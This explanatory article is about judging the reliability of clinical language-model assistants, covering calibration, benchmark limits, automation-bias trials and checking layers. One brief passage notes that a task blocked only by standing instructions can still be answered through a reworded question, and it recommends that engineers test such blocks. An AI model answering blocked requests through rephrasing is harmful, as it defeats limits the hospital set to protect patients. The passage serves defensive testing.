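A hospital can tell nurses that about 1 in 8 sepsis alerts is right because every alert means the same thing. No single accuracy figure can cover an assistant built on a language model, because doctors ask it for different kinds of help. One asks for an antibiotic dose, another for a summary of a 60-page record, and a third for possible causes of a rash and joint pain.

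A single answer can be hard to mark. An answer about a drug dose might give the right amount but the wrong interval, and leave out a warning about the patient's kidneys. Someone has to decide how much each mistake matters before calculating accuracy, so a published accuracy figure means little without its marking scheme.

A language model can also give different answers to the same question. It writes one fragment of text at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every possible next fragment. The software then picks one, usually with some randomness. A setting called *temperature* controls how often it picks an unlikely fragment. At a temperature of zero it always picks the most probable one, which makes the answers more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate.

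A sepsis model changes when the hospital installs a new version, but many language-model assistants run on a company's servers, and the company can replace the model without any action by the hospital. Last month's test results would then be for a model that the doctors no longer use.

Nobody can list in advance every task that doctors will give a tool built on a language model, because they can type whatever they like. The hospital should instead list the tasks that somebody has tested, with the results, and treat every other task as outside the reliability boundary. It can then read a random sample of perhaps 200 real questions a month, sort them by task, and test whichever untested task comes up most often.

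### Settings that a hospital can still show

An assistant's operating parameters are easier to state than its accuracy. The entries below are for an imaginary hospital.

| Setting | Example entry | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Exact name and release date; vendor gives 30 days' notice of a change | Engineers and investigators; the review committee needs the terms for changes |
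| Standing instructions | Full text that the software adds to every question, with dated revisions | Engineers and investigators; the committee should read it before approval |
| Sources searched | Hospital dosing guideline, revised 3 March, loaded 5 March | Clinicians, beside each answer; engineers, to keep it current |
| Patient data supplied | Current medicines, and notes and results from the past 30 days | Clinicians, beside each answer; patients who ask what the software reads |
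| Sampling settings | Temperature 0; maximum length 400 words | Engineers and investigators |
| Tasks blocked | Doses for children; chemotherapy | Clinicians, before they type a question; the committee |

For a clinician, the line about patient data is probably the most useful. If the assistant has received only 30 days of notes, its answer won't account for a drug reaction from two years ago and will read as if the patient had never had one. Clinicians also need to know where an answer comes from. Bjelogrlic and colleagues report that when the Geneva panel wrote down its concerns before seeing any framework, the origin of the information was among the indicators participants mentioned most.

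If a task is blocked only by a sentence in the model's standing instructions, the model may still answer a reworded question. An engineer should therefore try to get around the block before the hospital lists the task as blocked.

Investigators can't rely on asking the question again, because they may get a different answer. The log therefore has to contain the question, the patient data, the passages the search found and the answer.

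An engineer can check for a change of model by running the same 100 questions, with agreed answers, several times each night and recording how many answers are wrong and how often the recommended action differs between runs. A sudden change in either number may be the hospital's first sign that the vendor has replaced the model.

### Stated confidence and observed accuracy

An assistant's confidence estimate can be produced in at least three ways. The model may state it in the answer, as in "I am 90% sure", or the software may calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to fragments of text or from how closely several models agree. Testing one kind of estimate doesn't show that the others are accurate.

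In *DIASENTINEL*, Shueh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a language model's estimates of patients' risk of developing type 2 diabetes within a year. The model, a version of Qwen2.5-14B that they trained further on patient records, is part of a screening system that runs on the premises of a hospital in Taiwan. They compared its estimates with the outcomes of 4,982 patients, 300 of whom developed diabetes.

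| Patients | Stated risk | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,982, before correction | 21.3% on average | 6.0% |
| About 875 with an uncorrected score of 50% or more | At least 50% | 16% |
| All 4,982, after correction | 6.0% on average | 6.0% |
| 1,619 in the high-risk tier, after correction | 11.5% on average | 11.7% |
| 1,184 in the medium-risk tier, after correction | 4.8% on average | 5.2% |
| 2,179 in the low-risk tier, after correction | 2.4% on average | 2.2% |

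Before the correction, the stated risks added up to about 1,061 cases, more than three times the real number. A doctor who saw "50%" would have expected half of such patients to develop diabetes, but only about one in six did.

The team corrected the estimates with *Platt scaling*, which fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to patients whose outcomes are known. In terms of odds, the correction is

corrected odds = (raw odds)^*a* × e^*b*

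with *a* = 1.0049 and *b* = −1.5693. Since *a* is almost 1, this amounts to dividing the odds by about 4.8. A raw estimate of 50% has odds of 1 to 1, which become 1 to 4.8, or 17%. A raw estimate of 20% becomes 5%.

The close match after correction probably overstates slightly how accurate the corrected risks are. The 4,982 patients are exactly twice as many as the strict test set, so they probably include the patients the team used to fit the correction. The correction is also specific to one hospital. At a clinic where only 3% of patients develop diabetes in a year, the same formula would probably give risks that are too high, and someone would have to refit it.

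The tiers also miss some patients who later develop diabetes, which good calibration doesn't prevent. The team set the boundary of the low-risk tier so that the tiers above it would include at least 90% of future cases in the validation data. In the larger group, those tiers included only about 84%, leaving about 48 of the 300 patients who developed diabetes in the low-risk tier.

None of these figures tests the confidence a model states when a doctor asks for it. To test that, a hospital can ask the model for a percentage with each of several hundred answers, have clinicians mark the answers, and compare the percentages with the share marked right. If 100 answers came with "90% sure" and 72 were right, the screen should show 72% for such answers or no percentage. The hospital should also check whether the model gives higher percentages with right answers than with wrong ones, because a model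 that writes "90% sure" every time may be right 90% of the time without helping a doctor tell which answers are wrong.

It may be simpler to estimate the risk without a language model. Shueh and colleagues found that XGBoost, a standard method that uses decision trees, ranked patients about as well as the language model (AUROC 0.731 against 0.737) and did better on a measure that gives more weight to finding rare cases precisely (0.211 against 0.146). A hospital could estimate the risk with a model like XGBoost, whose limits are easier to state, and use the language model only to write the report.

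### What a high score on simulated cases leaves unstated

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, runs a language model as a panel of simulated doctors who ask questions, order tests and settle on a diagnosis. In a study that *Science* published in October 2026, the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references and in 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

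These results are impressive. They show that when a patient has a puzzling disease and the right information is available, the system is likely to name the disease and is worth consulting. The emergency result matters more for daily work because it shows that the advantage isn't confined to rare diseases.

*SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes a simulation in which a second program, the gatekeeper, answers each question or test order from the full text of the case. If the case doesn't contain a test result, the gatekeeper invents a realistic one. A judging program then compares the final diagnosis with the recorded one on a scale of 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. The simulation has no lost blood samples or late laboratory results, so the scores can't show what happens when an input is missing.

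*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Microsoft's earlier preprint, acknowledges that none of the journal cases involved a healthy patient or a harmless condition, so it could not measure false positives. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a serious disease, and the system finds 40 of those. It would score 80% on a test containing only the serious cases, whatever its false-positive rate. If it also names a serious disease in 2% of the other 950 patients, it gives 19 false alarms, and about two-thirds of its serious diagnoses are right. At 20%, it gives 190 false alarms, and only 17% of its serious diagnoses are right.

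A score also applies only to the settings under which the system was tested. In the October results, the system scored 83% on the hard cases, while a version designed to save money scored 81%. The 2025 preprint reports scores of 79.9%, 81.9% and 85.5% for three configurations on the same underlying model, depending on the budget for tests and on whether several panels worked in parallel. A hospital that buys "the system that scored 83%" should ask which configuration and underlying model it will get.

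Microsoft compared the system with individual physicians, not with teams of specialists, and did not measure treatment or patients' outcomes. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians make without its advice. The study should provide evidence on real patients, but it won't show how well physicians do when they have that advice.

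### Trained doctors who received wrong advice

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues studied 44 doctors in Pakistan using such advice in a randomised trial, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026 as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write questions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

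Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to read recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers offered half of the doctors unaltered recommendations and the other half recommendations with errors inserted for three of the six cases. Three physicians, who didn't know which group a doctor was in, graded each doctor's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

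| | Unaltered advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The preprint gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 points for the drop in the reasoning score. That drop is an average that includes the three cases with sound advice. If the doctors did equally well on those, the errors lowered their scores by about 28 points on the other three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

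The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training. It doesn't show that the training was useless, because every participant had received it and untrained doctors might have done worse. It also doesn't show that doctors would be better off without the assistant, because no group worked without one and a real system would rarely be wrong in half of its cases.

A hospital should therefore not rely on a training course as its main safeguard, and a course that only describes errors in general terms is unlikely to be enough. Staff could instead practise on the hospital's own assistant with errors planted in its answers, then learn which ones they missed. The assistant could also be set to show its answer only after the doctor has given an opinion. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians were more likely to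 defer to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before making their own judgement. This makes the timing of the answer an operating parameter that the committee should choose deliberately.

Warnings may help if they distinguish one answer from another. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up trial in which 72 trained doctors were given six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged across three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

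This is better evidence for disclosing reliability than most of the experiments with predictive tools provided, but it has two weaknesses. First, the doctors received the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so nobody can tell which of them helped. The traffic light seems more likely, since the benchmark figure was the same for every case. Second, people planted the errors. Other language models may detect planted errors fairly easily, but they may all make the same mistake when an error arises naturally. The tool could then show a green light beside a wrong answer, which would probably make that answer more persuasive than it would be with no light.

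### Citations and checking layers

DIASENTINEL shows what a more thorough design can do. When a doctor selects a patient, the system writes a five-part report from the past year's records and the American Diabetes Association's 2026 guideline. It works as follows:

1. Fixed rules pick out abnormal values, such as blood sugar in the range that precedes diabetes, and other rules label each trend as rising, stable or improving.
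2. A search finds relevant passages among 382 sections of the guideline.
3. A language model writes the report and attaches a source, section and page to each recommendation it takes from those passages. Advice without such support appears without a citation.
4. Four rule-based checks compare the report's risk, numbers, trends and citations with the data behind them.
5. A language model checks whether each cited passage supports the recommendation.
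6. The doctor sees the report, the results of the checks and the original records, which come straight from the database.

If the report describes blood sugar as rising and the records show it is stable, a panel opens with the two statements side by side. The doctor can accept or override each finding. The system never changes or blocks the report, and it keeps a log of every check. It also labels each patient's data by how many of four key measurements are available, so a doctor can see when an estimate is based on very little data.

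A citation with a page number lets a doctor check a recommendation in a minute, which also helps a vendor meet the FDA's test of independent review. But a report can cite a real page and still mislead if the search missed a passage containing an important exception. In a test with 50 questions, DIASENTINEL's search placed about 75% of the relevant passages among its first five results. The checks won't catch a missing exception because they examine only what the report contains.

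The rule-based checks caught all 12 errors that Shueh and colleagues planted and raised no false alarms on 12 clean examples. With only 12 planted errors, the true miss rate could still be as high as a quarter. The language model that checks the citations caught 16 of 20 unsupported recommendations. It gave identical verdicts in three runs at a temperature of zero, so it missed the same four each time. Shueh and colleagues note that the examples were all artificial and don't establish how reliable the checks are in a clinic.

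For three of the four that got through, the checking model had returned "uncertain", which the software counts as a pass, so the doctor did not see that result. An easy fix would be to display "uncertain" as a separate result, much as a system that abstains should give its reason. The same base model writes the reports and checks the citations, so it may repeat its own mistakes. A model from another family might catch more of them.

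When every check passes, the panel stays closed under a heading such as "Verified". A busy doctor could take this to mean that the advice is right for the patient. The checks show only that the report agrees with the records and the cited guideline passages, so "Matches records and cited guideline" would be a more accurate heading.

### Whether a general disclaimer states a boundary

Every DIASENTINEL report ends with a notice that it is "for clinical reference only". Many other products carry similar notices, such as "AI can make mistakes" or "Use clinical judgement".

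"For clinical reference only" does not state a reliability boundary, because a boundary has to include some cases and exclude others. The phrase applies equally to a patient with complete records and one with no blood tests, and to a tested task and an untested one, so it gives the doctor no reason to treat any of them differently.

The notice is also meant to make clear that the doctor decides. Shueh and colleagues present it as one way of keeping the system in a supporting role, along with not letting it prescribe drugs or recommend specific doses. That restriction is a clear limit, because a doctor can tell which requests fall outside it. Reminding doctors that they decide may also be worthwhile, but it is unlikely to prevent many errors. The doctors in the first Qazi trial had 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a language model's answers critically. Wrong advice still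 lowered their scores, even though the training taught them more than a disclaimer could.

A vendor might reply that a general disclaimer is the only honest one for an assistant that can receive any question. But the vendor knows which tasks it has tested, and can name them. For DIASENTINEL, the published results would support a notice like this:

> This tool estimates the risk of new type 2 diabetes within one year. It was tested on records from one hospital and has not yet been checked separately for men and women, or by department. About 1 in 6 patients who developed diabetes were in the low-risk group. The tool does not choose drugs or doses.

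Doctors need most of this information only once, so it can be covered in training or placed one click away. The sentence about the low-risk group should appear beside every low-risk result, because without it a doctor might decide not to repeat a blood test. If a patient's key measurements are missing, the report should list them first.
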